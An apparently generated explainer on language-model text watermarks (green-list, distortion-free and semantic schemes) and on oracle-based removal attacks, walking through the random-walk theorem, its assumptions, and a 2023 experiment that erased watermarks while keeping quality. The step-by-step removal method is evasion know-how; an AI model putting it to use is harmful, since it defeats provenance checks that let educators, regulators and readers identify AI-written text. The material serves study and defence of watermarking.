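# Oracle-based removal of watermarks from language-model text, and whether re-embedding the watermark is a defence

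## How a text watermark works and what it means to remove one

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words, controlled by a secret key. Readers do not notice the pattern, but whoever holds the key can recognise the model's output with a statistical test. Current schemes are based on proposals from 2022 and 2023. Several large AI companies began to use them in 2026, mainly because European Union law now requires AI-generated text to be identifiable by machine.

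An oracle-based attack tries to remove a watermark through many small changes to the text. An open-source model proposes each change, and the attacker keeps only those that a judge of quality accepts. The attacker needs neither the key nor the detector. Some researchers argue from a theorem that the attack defeats every possible watermark, while others argue from experiments that it mostly fails in practice. One proposed defence is re-embedding, or passing a text through the watermarking model again before anyone checks where it came from.

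A watermark puts evidence that a machine wrote a text into the text as it is being written. Other software guesses this from style, but Carmona, Irureta and colleagues note in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) that such classifiers fail under simple paraphrasing. Because a watermark is part of the words themselves, it also survives copying and pasting, unlike a label in a file's metadata.

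### Next-token sampling and the green list

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and a typical vocabulary has 50,000 or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

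A text watermark is possible because a language model chooses between suitable words at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" would fit next, and a random number normally determines which one appears. A long text has hundreds of such choices, and someone who controls them can leave a pattern without making the prose worse.

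The best-known way of doing this comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. With a secret key added, their scheme does the following for each new token:

1. The program takes the preceding token and hashes it together with the key. (A hash turns its input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.)
2. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green list", holding a fraction γ of the tokens, and a "red list", holding the rest.
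3. The program adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. Softmax turns the altered logits into probabilities, and the program draws the next token as usual.

The effect of δ depends on how certain the model is about the next token. With δ = 2, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. If green tokens had half the probability before the boost, they have 88% after it. But if the model gave 99% to a single red token, that token is still chosen at least 93% of the time. Keeping such tokens likely is the advantage over a cruder version in the same paper, which bans red tokens outright and so might stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

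Detection does not involve the language model. The detector recomputes the split at each position from the key and the preceding token, then counts how many tokens are green. An author who knew nothing of the lists would land on green about a fraction γ of the time. For a text of T tokens of which G are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in unmarked text. The z-score therefore gives the surplus in standard deviations. For example, a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 would have 100 green tokens on average by chance, so if it has 150, the surplus is 50. The standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07, and z = 50/√50, which happens to be the same number. An unmarked text would score this high less than once in a trillion times.

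### False positives, length and predictable text

The detector flags a text when its z-score exceeds a chosen threshold, which sets the false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts wrongly flagged. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use z > 4 as an example, for a false positive rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. In the 200-token case, a text needs at least 129 green tokens to exceed this threshold. The researchers generated about 500 marked texts of that length with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, using γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The test detected 98.4% of these texts, which averaged 159.5 green tokens.

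Companies often report results at a higher false positive rate. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, gives OpenAI's figures for textGrain, the watermark the company announced in October 2026. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. A detection rate means little without its false positive rate, because a detector at 1% would wrongly flag about 100 of 10,000 human-written essays, while one at 3 × 10⁻⁵ would most likely flag none.

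In the formula, z grows with the square root of T if the share of green tokens stays the same, so a text twice as long scores about 1.4 times as high.

Repetition can distort the calculation because the formula treats each token as independent evidence. If the key happens to put "Obama" on the green list after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name forty times would contain forty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

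Predictable text is a harder problem, since a watermark can only act where the model has a real choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure the amount of choice with a quantity they call spike entropy. For a list of token probabilities p₁, p₂, … and a constant m that depends on γ and δ, it is the sum of pₖ/(1 + m·pₖ) over all tokens. It is lowest when one token has all the probability and highest when the probability is evenly spread. If S is a lower bound on its average over a text, the expected number of green tokens is at least

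γαTS / (1 + (α − 1)γ), where α = e^δ

In the OPT-1.3B experiment, the average spike entropy was 0.807, which gives a lower bound of 142 green tokens in 200, below the observed 159.5. The texts that escaped detection typically repeated training data nearly word for word. Anthropic makes the same point with the example of Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica", and says that computer code generally carries less of the watermark than other writing. OpenAI likewise found detection "substantially lower" where word choice is less flexible, as in mathematics.

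### What an edit does to the score

In the green-list scheme, changing one token can damage the evidence at its own position and at the next one, whose green list depended on it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues work through a text of 1,000 tokens, all green, in which an attacker changes 200. An attacker who knew the lists could turn 400 tokens red, and z would still be 6.3. An attacker who does not know them turns only about 200 red, since half of the affected positions come out green by chance, and z is then about 19.

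Shorter and more weakly marked texts are much more fragile. Suppose an editor replaces a random fraction f of the tokens without knowing the lists. A position keeps its evidence only if both the token and its predecessor are intact, which has probability (1 − f)², so z shrinks by that factor on average. Changing a quarter of the tokens takes the 200-token text from 7.07 to 3.98, just under the threshold of 4. If the lists depend on the four preceding tokens, as in some variants, five tokens in a row must be intact, and z falls to about 1.7. Rijo reports that in OpenAI's measurements of textGrain, detection drops to 17% once 25% of the words change.

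A longer context makes the watermark harder to learn. A split that depends on a single token recurs often, so an attacker who collects enough marked text can learn which words are green after a given token. The attacker can then spoof the watermark, which means making text that the model did not write test as watermarked. Carmona and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which watermarks that are harder to learn tend to be easier to erase.

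### Two other families of watermark

The green list slightly distorts the model's probabilities. A second family of watermarks preserves them, on average over keys, and changes only the source of the randomness used to choose tokens. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, in which the French AI company Mistral presents its own scheme, explains the idea with coin tosses. Someone who generates heads and tails from a secret seed gets a sequence that looks fair to everybody else, but can replay the seed later and check for a match. Twelve tosses would all match by chance once in 4,096 tries. For text, the key and the preceding tokens yield a pseudorandom number for each candidate token. The program combines these numbers with the model's probabilities so that each token is still chosen exactly as often as it should be, and the detector later checks whether the chosen tokens had suspiciously high numbers. SynthID-Text,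 which Google DeepMind published in 2024, belongs to this family, and Claude's watermark is a version of it. The watermark doesn't reduce quality at any single step, but a fixed key can make a model repeatedly answer the same prompt in the same way, which is why Mistral switches between several hidden sets of keys. This family is no harder to remove than the green list. The pseudorandom numbers still depend on the preceding few tokens, and when Carmona and colleagues paraphrased SynthID text from OPT-1.3B, about 66% of the signal disappeared.

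A third family of schemes tries to fix that weakness by tying the key to what a passage means, since a paraphrase changes the words but is supposed to keep the meaning. These schemes use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that similar meanings get similar numbers. One of them, SIR, derives the green list from an embedding of everything written so far. Another, SemStamp, divides the space of possible sentence meanings into regions, and the model rewrites each sentence until it falls into a region that the key allows. Carmona and colleagues found that an attacker can forge the existing paraphrase-resistant watermarks most of the time. Their own scheme, KeyedLex, instead derives the key from the grammar of the previous sentence, because they reason that rewording seldom changes the mix of nouns, verbs and prepositions. Under attack it still lost about half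 of its signal, compared with two thirds for the best alternative.

### Strong watermarks, weak watermarks and three attackers

The literature defines a watermark's resistance to removal in two ways. A weak watermark resists a stated set of changes, such as edits to fewer than a quarter of the tokens. A strong watermark cannot be removed by any attacker with limited computing power without a marked loss of quality.

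Under the weak definition, a watermark only has to survive attacks that change a limited amount of the text. The guarantee that Kirchenbauer and colleagues offer, that removal means modifying a significant fraction of the tokens, is of this kind. Under the strong definition, the attacker may change any amount, and the attack succeeds if the watermark is gone and the new text answers the original prompt as well as the old one did. An attacker who removes the watermark by replacing every word has therefore not broken any weak guarantee, but if the new text is as good as the old one, the watermark was not strong. The new text need not keep the original's meaning, since a student who wants an essay on the French Revolution can use a different essay on the subject.

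Removing a watermark can mean bringing the text below the detector's threshold or, more strictly, eliminating every trace of the original pattern. If an attack lowers a text's z-score from 7 to 3, the text passes as unmarked at a threshold of 4, but it still holds a residual signal from the original watermark that a longer sample or a more sensitive test might pick up.

Whether a watermark holds also depends on what the attacker has to work with, and it helps to keep three attackers apart.

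In a simple editing attack, the attacker swaps synonyms, introduces typos, translates the text or runs it through a paraphrasing program, with no way to check during the process whether the watermark is gone. Other attacks are more careful. Researchers have trained paraphrasers specifically to evade a known scheme, and Carmona and colleagues assume an attacker who has read the published design, has samples of watermarked text and chooses a method accordingly.

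An attacker who can query the detector can remove a watermark much more easily, because the detector's answers show which changes worked and when to stop. The obvious remedy is to restrict access to the detector, as some companies do. OpenAI gives access case by case to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers and similar bodies, and for some companies that must check their own output.

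The attacker in an oracle-based attack has no detector or key and doesn't need to know which watermarking scheme is in use. Instead, the attacker uses two oracles, a term security researchers use for any black box that answers queries. A quality oracle scores how good a text is as an answer to its prompt; another language model acting as a grader could serve as one. A perturbation oracle makes a small random change to a text, with some chance of keeping its quality. Neither contains any information about the watermark, so restricting access to the detector does not prevent this attack. A public detector would also count as an oracle in the general sense, but from here on the word refers only to the quality and perturbation oracles.

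### What companies deploy in late 2026, and what the law requires

Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) summarises Article 50 of the EU AI Act as requiring companies whose systems produce synthetic text, images, sound or video to mark that output in a machine-readable form. Under Article 50, the technical solutions must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". That qualification matters a great deal for text, because what is feasible there is in dispute. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and the grace period for systems already on the market ran to 2 December, according to Timewell (2026).

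The law does not specifically require watermarking. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) covers watermarking, structural marking, metadata, logging and after-the-fact detection. Of these, only logging, where the provider keeps a record of what its model wrote, leaves nothing in the text for an attacker to remove.

A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, and Search Engine Journal lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic among those that accepted the section on marking and detection. Signatories commit to marking generated text and to giving eligible outside bodies a way to check for the mark. According to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, the code's glossary excludes texts under 200 tokens. At about that length,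 OpenAI's detector still misses one passage in five.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all watermark text now, though to different extents. Google DeepMind developed SynthID-Text and tested it on part of the traffic of its Gemini models, where users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. Anthropic watermarks the output of its supported Claude models worldwide, including many models from before August 2026. On some of the older ones, the watermark may not work reliably if a user changes the sampling settings, as one would expect of a scheme applied during sampling. OpenAI has been more cautious. In October it announced watermarking for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU only, with an opt-in for software developers elsewhere, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection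 "early technologies with significant limitations".

None of these companies claims that its watermark survives rewriting. Anthropic warns on its help page that heavy editing, paraphrase or translation may leave nothing to detect. OpenAI says it treats text differently from images because of "how easily it can be rewritten, translated, or edited". Developers soon built tools to remove the watermarks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*, reports that one free tool, which took about five hours to build, had passed 14,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by 19 August. The tool does not guarantee that the watermark is gone, and its users cannot check. Outsiders cannot easily judge either, because as of mid-August Anthropic had not published any false positive or false negative rates, according to The Next Web (2026).

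By the companies' own account, then, the watermarks in use are weak ones. Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that a complete rewrite removes the mark, but argues that such a text is arguably no longer AI-generated. This is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but much less convincing if a second language model did, because then a machine chose every word in both versions.

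## The case that any watermark can be removed

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no watermark can survive a complete rewrite by another model. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if an attacker can grade texts and make small random changes that eventually lead from any good answer to any other. The attack in their proof works the same way on every scheme, and the attacker does not need a model as good as the one that wrote the text. Zhang and colleagues presented a revised version of the paper in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

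Most prompts have very many good answers. Under any given key, only a small share of them can count as watermarked, because otherwise the detector would often flag people who never used the model. An attacker who could pick a good answer at random would therefore almost always get an unmarked one. A weak model can't write good answers from scratch, but it may be able to reach them by changing the watermarked answer in small steps, as long as there is some way to reject changes that make the answer bad.

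### What counts as removal

Zhang and colleagues start from a quality function, Q. For a prompt x and a response y, Q(x, y) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well y answers x. Q must apply to any text, whoever wrote it.

The attacker receives the prompt x and the watermarked text y, and produces a new text y′. The attack succeeds if the detector does not flag y′ and y′ is at least as good as y, meaning Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y). An attacker "ε-breaks" a scheme if the attack succeeds with probability at least ε for every prompt and every model that the scheme covers. Zhang and colleagues use this strict definition rather than a looser one that would tolerate a small loss of quality.

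They also define the false positive rate over the random choice of key. For any fixed text, the detector must flag it with probability at most ε_pos, so the definition requires no assumptions about how people write. An attacker cannot count on a success rate above 1 − ε_pos, because the detector may flag even a text that somebody wrote without any help.

In other respects the definitions favour the defender. The detector is private and sees both the prompt and the response, and the company may change the model's internals to embed the watermark. The attacker may only send prompts to the watermarked model and run weaker open-source models. An attack that works under these conditions also works against a public detector.

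### The accept-or-reject walk

Zhang and colleagues call the perturbation oracle, P, ε_pert-preserving if, for every prompt and text, the variation it returns is at least as good as the text it came from with probability at least ε_pert. This probability can be low but not zero. One way to build such an oracle is to use a small model that fills in a blanked-out phrase.

The attack then runs as follows:

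1. The quality oracle grades the watermarked text. This grade, q₀, becomes the floor.
2. The perturbation oracle proposes a random variation on the current text.
3. If the variation's grade is at least q₀, it replaces the current text. Otherwise the attacker throws it away and keeps the current text.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and takes whatever text is left.

The minimum acceptable quality stays at q₀, the grade of the original text, throughout. The text may improve and then get worse again, but it never falls below q₀, so small losses cannot build up, provided that the quality oracle is exact. None of the four steps uses the watermark.

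Zhang and colleagues model the attack as a random walk on a graph. Every possible text is a point, and an arrow runs from one text to another if the perturbation oracle could turn the first into the second in a single step. Each arrow's weight is the probability of that step. They delete all texts with a grade below q₀, so the walk stays on the graph of high-quality answers.

The graph must be irreducible, which means that the walk can get from any good text to any other. It must also be aperiodic, which means that the walk does not visit groups of texts in a fixed cycle, such as one half on even steps and the other half on odd steps. If both conditions hold, a standard theorem shows that the probability of finding the walk at any given text approaches a fixed value as the walk goes on, wherever it began. These values together form the stationary distribution, π.

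The mixing time is the number of steps after which the walk is within a small distance ε_dist of π from every possible starting point. Zhang and colleagues use the bound

mixing time ≤ O( 1/(1 − g) · log( 1/(π_min · ε_dist) ) )

Here π_min is the probability of the least likely text under π, and g is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of step probabilities. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, but its logarithm grows only in proportion to length, so the logarithm in the bound stays fairly small. The factor 1/(1 − g) can raise the bound much more. If the good answers form two large clusters with very few arrows between them, the walk stays in one cluster for a long time, g is close to 1 and the bound becomes very large. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate g for any real writing task.

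### An illustration with ten word slots

As an illustration that is not from the paper, suppose a text has ten slots, each of which can hold either of two equally good synonyms, such as "big" and "large". Nothing else in the text can change, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 good versions. The key makes one synonym in each slot green, the watermarking model always uses the green one, and the detector flags any version with at least nine green words. Of the 1,024 versions, 11 meet that test, so the false positive rate is about 1.1%.

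In each accepted step, the attacker picks one slot at random and redraws its word by tossing a coin. Once this has happened to a slot, its word is no longer evidence about the key. The average number of accepted steps before every slot has had a redraw is

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29.3

The last untouched slot accounts for ten of these steps on average, because each step has only a one in ten chance of hitting it. If the perturbation oracle proposes an unsuitable word three times out of four, and the quality oracle rejects those words, the attacker needs about 117 proposals. After that, all 1,024 versions are equally likely, and the detector flags the text about 1.1% of the time, the same rate as for unmarked text.

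The text usually falls below the detection threshold much sooner. After t accepted steps, the expected number of green words is 5 + 5 × 0.9ᵗ, which is about 6.7 after ten steps. Evading the detector therefore takes fewer steps than mixing, which removes all of the remaining signal.

For this walk, g is 0.9 and π_min is 1/1,024. If ε_dist is 0.01 and we take the constant hidden in the O as 1, the general bound gives 115 accepted steps. A direct calculation shows that 66 are enough, because by then the chance that any slot remains untouched is below 1%.

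Ordinary prose is harder for the attacker because the word slots are not independent. A change that would be fine by itself can clash with the rest of the sentence.

### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem has three conditions:

- For any fixed text, the probability over keys that the detector flags it is at most ε_pos.
- The perturbation oracle is ε_pert-preserving.
- For every model, every prompt and every quality level q from q_min up to 1, the graph of texts with quality at least q is irreducible and aperiodic. Here q_min is the median quality of the watermarked responses, for whichever model and prompt this median is lowest.

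Under these conditions, Zhang and colleagues prove that a single attacker breaks the scheme with a probability of about (1 − ε_pos)/2. The attack takes on the order of t_max/ε_pert proposals, where t_max is the longest mixing time among the graphs. With a false positive rate of 10% and an oracle that preserves quality half the time, the attack succeeds with a probability of about 45%.

A guarantee of less than one half is much weaker than the paper's informal summary, in which the attack works with probability close to one. The missing half comes from the choice of the median. The third condition only covers quality levels from the median up, so the proof promises nothing when the watermarked text is of below-median quality. An extended version of the theorem replaces the median with the v-th percentile, for any v, and gives the success probability as

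ε = (1 − v/100) · (1 − ε_pos) · (1 − ε_dist) · Pr[enough proposals are accepted]

The last factor is the probability that the quality oracle accepts at least as many proposals as the walk needs to mix. The attacker can raise it towards 1 by making more proposals. In the ten-slot example, 340 proposals produce at least 66 accepted steps more than 99% of the time. All versions there are equally good, so v can be 0, and the formula gives a removal probability of at least 0.989 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%.

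Lowering v brings the guarantee close to the ceiling of 1 − ε_pos but makes the third condition harder to meet, because more quality levels must then have a connected graph. The condition is also hard to meet at the highest levels. It covers every level up to a perfect score of 1, so even the best possible answers must be reachable from one another through small steps that never lower the quality.

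The proof follows the four factors of the formula. The watermarked text has quality at least q_min with probability at least 1 − v/100. If it does, and if the quality oracle accepts enough proposals, the walk mixes and the distribution of the final text is within ε_dist of π. The attacker chose the perturbation oracle without knowing the key, so π does not depend on the key. The final text is therefore like text written by someone who had never heard of the watermark, and the detector flags it with probability at most ε_pos. Its quality is at least q₀ because the attacker rejected every proposal of lower quality.

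The attack works because the detector must keep its false-positive rate within ε_pos. If it flagged the final text more often than that, it would also flag some unwatermarked text too often. The argument doesn't depend on the watermark's design, so it applies equally to a green list, a scheme that preserves the model's probabilities, and one that ties the key to the text's meaning.

One step in the proof needs a small repair. The distribution π also depends on the floor q₀, which is the grade of the watermarked text. The key may have influenced that grade, so π may depend on the key. In a contrived example, the key picks a grade, say 83 out of 100, the model writes an essay with exactly that grade, and the detector flags every essay graded 83. If essays become much rarer with each extra point, a walk that cannot fall below 83 will spend most of its time at 83, and the detector will keep flagging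 the result. The attacker can avoid this by fixing the floor in advance, without looking at the text's grade, and accepting that the final text may be slightly worse than the original. The gap matters little in practice, because such a scheme would have to write worse essays on purpose under some keys.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem doesn't establish how long removal takes. In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on the original proof, point out that the theorem guarantees only that the walk eventually succeeds and gives no exact condition for when the watermark disappears. An attacker who follows the theorem needs an upper bound on the mixing time to know when to stop, and nobody has one for real prose. Whether the attack is efficient, as the informal summary claims, therefore depends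 on how fast the walk mixes.

### Why the authors expect both assumptions to hold

For the quality oracle, Zhang and colleagues rely on the idea that checking a piece of work is no harder than producing it. A model that can write a good essay should also be able to recognise one, and the oracle only has to judge texts up to the standard of the watermarked model's own output. An attacker with no other judge can use the watermarked model itself. In *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, a talk about the paper, Barak (2023) describes a student who asks the model to grade the essay.

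The company could not easily stop this by watermarking the grader's replies too. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) observe in *Watermarking in the Sand* that a grade can be a single number or a yes or no, which is far too short to hold a watermark. If the company refused to grade essays, the student could use an open-source model instead.

Everyday experience offers plenty of support for the idea that checking an output is easier than generating it, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof. The idea is also less convincing for some kinds of text than for others. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) disputes it for computer code, where testing quality reliably is itself an unsolved problem.

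Zhang and colleagues call the assumption about the perturbation oracle "more subtle", and they concede that it fails for some prompts. If a prompt asks for the solution to a set of linear equations in a prescribed format, there is only one good answer, so the walk cannot move to another. But that answer could not have carried a watermark in the first place, because the model had no alternatives to choose from. In their slides, Zhang and colleagues draw the same contrast between a request for research suggestions, which has many good answers, and a question about who is president of the United States.

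From this they conclude that the assumption should hold wherever watermarking is feasible. A watermark needs a large set of good answers, from which the key selects a small part. The attacker needs the same large set, but a perturbation oracle can fail on most attempts as long as it sometimes succeeds, whereas a watermarking model has to produce good text nearly every time.

This defence establishes that there must be many good answers, but not that small steps connect them. There are many good ways to fill a crossword grid, for example, so a key could be used to choose among them, but replacing one word usually ruins every word that crosses it. An attacker would have to refill a whole corner at a time, which is much harder for a weak model. Essays are easier to edit than crosswords, but an argument in the last paragraph may still depend on a claim in the first.

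Irreducibility, the theorem's third condition, is sufficient for the attack but not always necessary. Suppose that good essays for and against a proposal form two separate clusters because everything in between is incoherent. The condition then fails, but if the key affected only the choice of words, the walk can still erase the watermark without leaving the "for" cluster. If the key also determined which side the essay took, a trace of the watermark would remain.

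Zhang and colleagues discuss a related worry, that good answers a model would almost never write might be disconnected from the rest. They weight each text by its probability under the model, so these answers hardly count. That deals with rare texts, but two large, poorly connected clusters of ordinary essays would still be a problem. How fast real text mixes has to be measured, and *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) reports much slower mixing and less reliable judges than the theorem needs.

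The authors also expect the balance to shift towards the attacker as models improve. A better model can judge answers and propose changes more effectively, but it does not give the company any new place to hide a watermark. In their thought experiment, a prompt has N good answers, and the attacker adds the condition that a hash function must turn the answer into a number within a range that only one answer in N would hit. On average, one good answer is left. A model capable enough to find it has no alternatives to choose between, which leaves no opportunity to add a watermark.

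Zhang and colleagues offer the example only as intuition, and in 2023 models could not compute even simple hash functions. The method involves no random walk, and an attacker who can use it does not need a perturbation oracle. But it requires a model that will follow the extra condition and still write well, which demands much more than filling in a blanked-out phrase.

### The 2023 experiment

Zhang and colleagues built a version of the attack to test whether it could work on real text. They used Llama2-7B, a small open model from Meta, to continue news articles from their first 20 tokens, usually for 200 tokens. They watermarked the output with three schemes: KGW, the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues; Unigram, a variant designed to withstand a limited number of edits; and EXP, which preserves the model's probabilities.

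An older and weaker model, T5-XL, proposed replacements for one short span of words at a time. A reward model, which learns from human preferences to score responses, judged the changes. Because it missed simple faults such as repetition and bad punctuation, the researchers usually had GPT-3.5 check the changes it approved. They used GPT-4 only to compare the finished texts with the originals.

| Scheme | Mean z-score before | Mean z-score after | GPT-4 preference score |
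|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| EXP | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

The preference score counts +1 when GPT-4 strongly prefers the new text, −1 when it strongly prefers the original, and 0 otherwise. A mean of −0.09 means GPT-4 strongly preferred the original more often than the new text, by a margin of 9 in every 100 comparisons. That is a small loss, but the scale is coarse. If GPT-4 found the new text slightly worse in every comparison, the score would still be 0.

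The quality oracle mattered. When T5 wrote 40 continuations by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the Llama text in all 40 cases. T5 could not have produced the final texts alone, so the results fit the claim that a weak model can remove a stronger model's watermark with an oracle's help.

In one run detailed in the paper, z fell from 7.34 to 4.59 after ten accepted steps, 1.66 after twenty and −0.26 after forty-five. GPT-4 rated the text equal to the original at every stage shown. Across 12 randomly chosen prompts, z also fell steadily, while GPT-4's score moved up and down around zero.

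The experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem than these numbers suggest, partly because the researchers used the detector to decide when to stop. They scored each intermediate text and stopped when z fell below 1.645, the threshold for a false positive rate of 5%. An attacker without the key cannot do this. The stopping rule also explains why the KGW average is so close to 1.645. If the walks had mixed fully, the average would be about 0, so these texts still held some of the watermark signal. They would still have passed easily as unwatermarked at the schemes' usual thresholds, 4 for KGW and 6 for Unigram.

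The published averages cover only the texts on which the attack succeeded, so they measure how good the successes were but not how often the attack failed. The researchers had also filtered out poor watermarked texts, such as very repetitive ones, beforehand. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the attack "does not work perfectly or very efficiently".

### Keeping the quality without keeping the meaning

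The traced run continues a news story about Hakeem Butler, an American football player at a scouting event. In the watermarked version, Butler travels to Indianapolis "from the middle of Iowa on a bus". After ten accepted steps he drives there from Iowa City, after twenty he sets out from Sioux City, and after forty from Marshalltown. The quotation "I'm not a benchwarmer" also becomes "I always stand out". GPT-4 still rated the two versions as equally good, and they may well be equally good continuations of a news article, even though the story has changed.

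Zhang and colleagues state that the attack "does not preserve the semantics of the output", and they treat this as an advantage over paraphrasing, which has to keep the meaning. They argue that an attacker mainly cares whether the output is a good answer. Someone spreading disinformation, for example, needs a convincing article about an invented event, but the details can vary.

The theorem also depends on this freedom. If a prompt asks for a story, the model can choose the characters' names and appearance, and a watermark could lie in those choices. A paraphrase would keep them, so it might not remove the watermark, however many words it changed. An attacker who only has to write an equally good story can rename the characters. If the prompt fixes the names, the attacker can't change them, but the model can't hide a watermark in them either.

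Popular accounts often miss the distinction. TDWI's *What Is AI Watermarking* (2026) explains removal entirely through paraphrase, which preserves a text's meaning while destroying the word choices that hold the watermark. This describes simple rewriting fairly, but it suggests that a watermark in the meaning would be safe. Specialists sometimes miss the distinction too. Francati and colleagues describe the perturbation oracle as one that allows "small edits preserving semantics". The original paper encourages this reading, since its examples of a perturbation include changing a word without changing the text's meaning. A single step may well preserve the meaning, but hundreds of accepted steps can together change it.

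Other researchers deliberately set the attacker a harder task. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it both evades the detector and preserves the content of the marked text. A watermark can do well on that test without being strong in Zhang and colleagues' sense, because their attacker may discard the content as long as the text keeps its quality grade.

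The appropriate standard depends on what the attacker wants from the text. For a school essay or a fake review, any good answer will do. But someone who has asked a model to summarise a medical study needs the findings to stay the same, and a quality oracle that checks only whether the summary reads well could let the walk change them. The oracle would also need to check the facts, and each additional check leaves fewer texts for the walk to move through.

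## Why this attack is harder to resist than simple edits

Several text watermarking schemes now come with a proof that the watermark survives any change to a limited share of the text. These proofs do not cover an oracle-based attack, because the attacker limits only the loss of quality and can make as many changes as the quality oracle will accept.

### How random substitution weakens the signal

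Replacing a random fraction r of the tokens reduces the average z-score of the green-list scheme by a factor of (1 − r)², because whether a token counts as green also depends on the token before it. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) describes the Unigram scheme, which uses a single green list for the whole text. Whether a token counts as green then depends only on the token itself, so the z-score falls only by a factor of 1 − r.

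The table gives the average z-score for texts that start with 75% green tokens, when half of the vocabulary is green.

| Tokens replaced | 200 tokens, one-token context | 200 tokens, fixed list | 800 tokens, one-token context | 800 tokens, fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 14.14 |
| 30% | 3.46 | 4.95 | 6.93 | 9.90 |
| 50% | 1.77 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 7.07 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 1.41 |

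A longer text helps a great deal against moderate editing. When half the tokens are replaced, an 800-token text watermarked with a one-token context scores the same as a 200-token text watermarked with a fixed list. But the length needed rises steeply with r, the fraction of tokens replaced. To keep the average z-score at 4, the one-token scheme needs 64/(1 − r)⁴ tokens. That is 64 tokens for an untouched text, 1,024 if an editor replaces half of it, and 640,000, the length of several novels, if the editor replaces 90%. A fixed list needs 6,400 tokens at 90%, but no length is enough for either scheme if the editor replaces every token.

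Experiments broadly agree with this arithmetic. In *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024), the watermark stayed detectable, at a false positive rate below 5%, when random substitution hit fewer than 30% of the tokens. It was lost above 50%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried a more realistic attack, in which the language model T5-Large replaced short spans at random positions until it reached a set limit. With a limit of 10% of the text, the detector's AUC fell by only 0.01. (AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one.)

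A design that does not depend on neighbouring words can do better still. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark that uses a long secret sequence of random numbers to drive the model's choices. The detector looks for the best match between the text and any part of this sequence, allowing for inserted or deleted words. With two small models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, it could reliably detect passages of 35 tokens at a false positive rate of 1%, even after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. On ordinary requests to Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, whose wording is more predictable, it detected only about a quarter of the responses before any attack, although their median length was around 100 tokens.

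### Guarantees for a limited number of edits

Random edits are easier to resist than edits by an attacker who knows which tokens are green and can target them. Guarantees against such an attacker are stated in terms of edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another.

Zhao and colleagues give a guarantee of this kind for Unigram. They state that η edits to a text of n tokens lower its z-score by at most a constant times η/√n, provided that η is not too large. Their constant is too small. It is 1.25 when half of the vocabulary is green, but turning one green token red lowers z by 2/√n. With 2 as the constant, the 200-token text in the table stays above a threshold of 4 after any 21 edits, and the 800-token text after any 143. Detection thus survives any edits to about 10% of the shorter text and 18% of the longer one. This share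 can never reach 25%, because the surplus of green tokens is a quarter of the text.

The strongest guarantees come from pseudorandom codes, a cryptographic tool. Such a code produces strings of bits that look random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recognise them even if they contain errors. The language model uses these bits as its source of randomness when it picks tokens, and the detector later recovers a damaged copy from the text. Replacing words flips some of the bits, which error-correcting codes handle well. Inserting or deleting words is harder to handle because it shifts every bit that follows.

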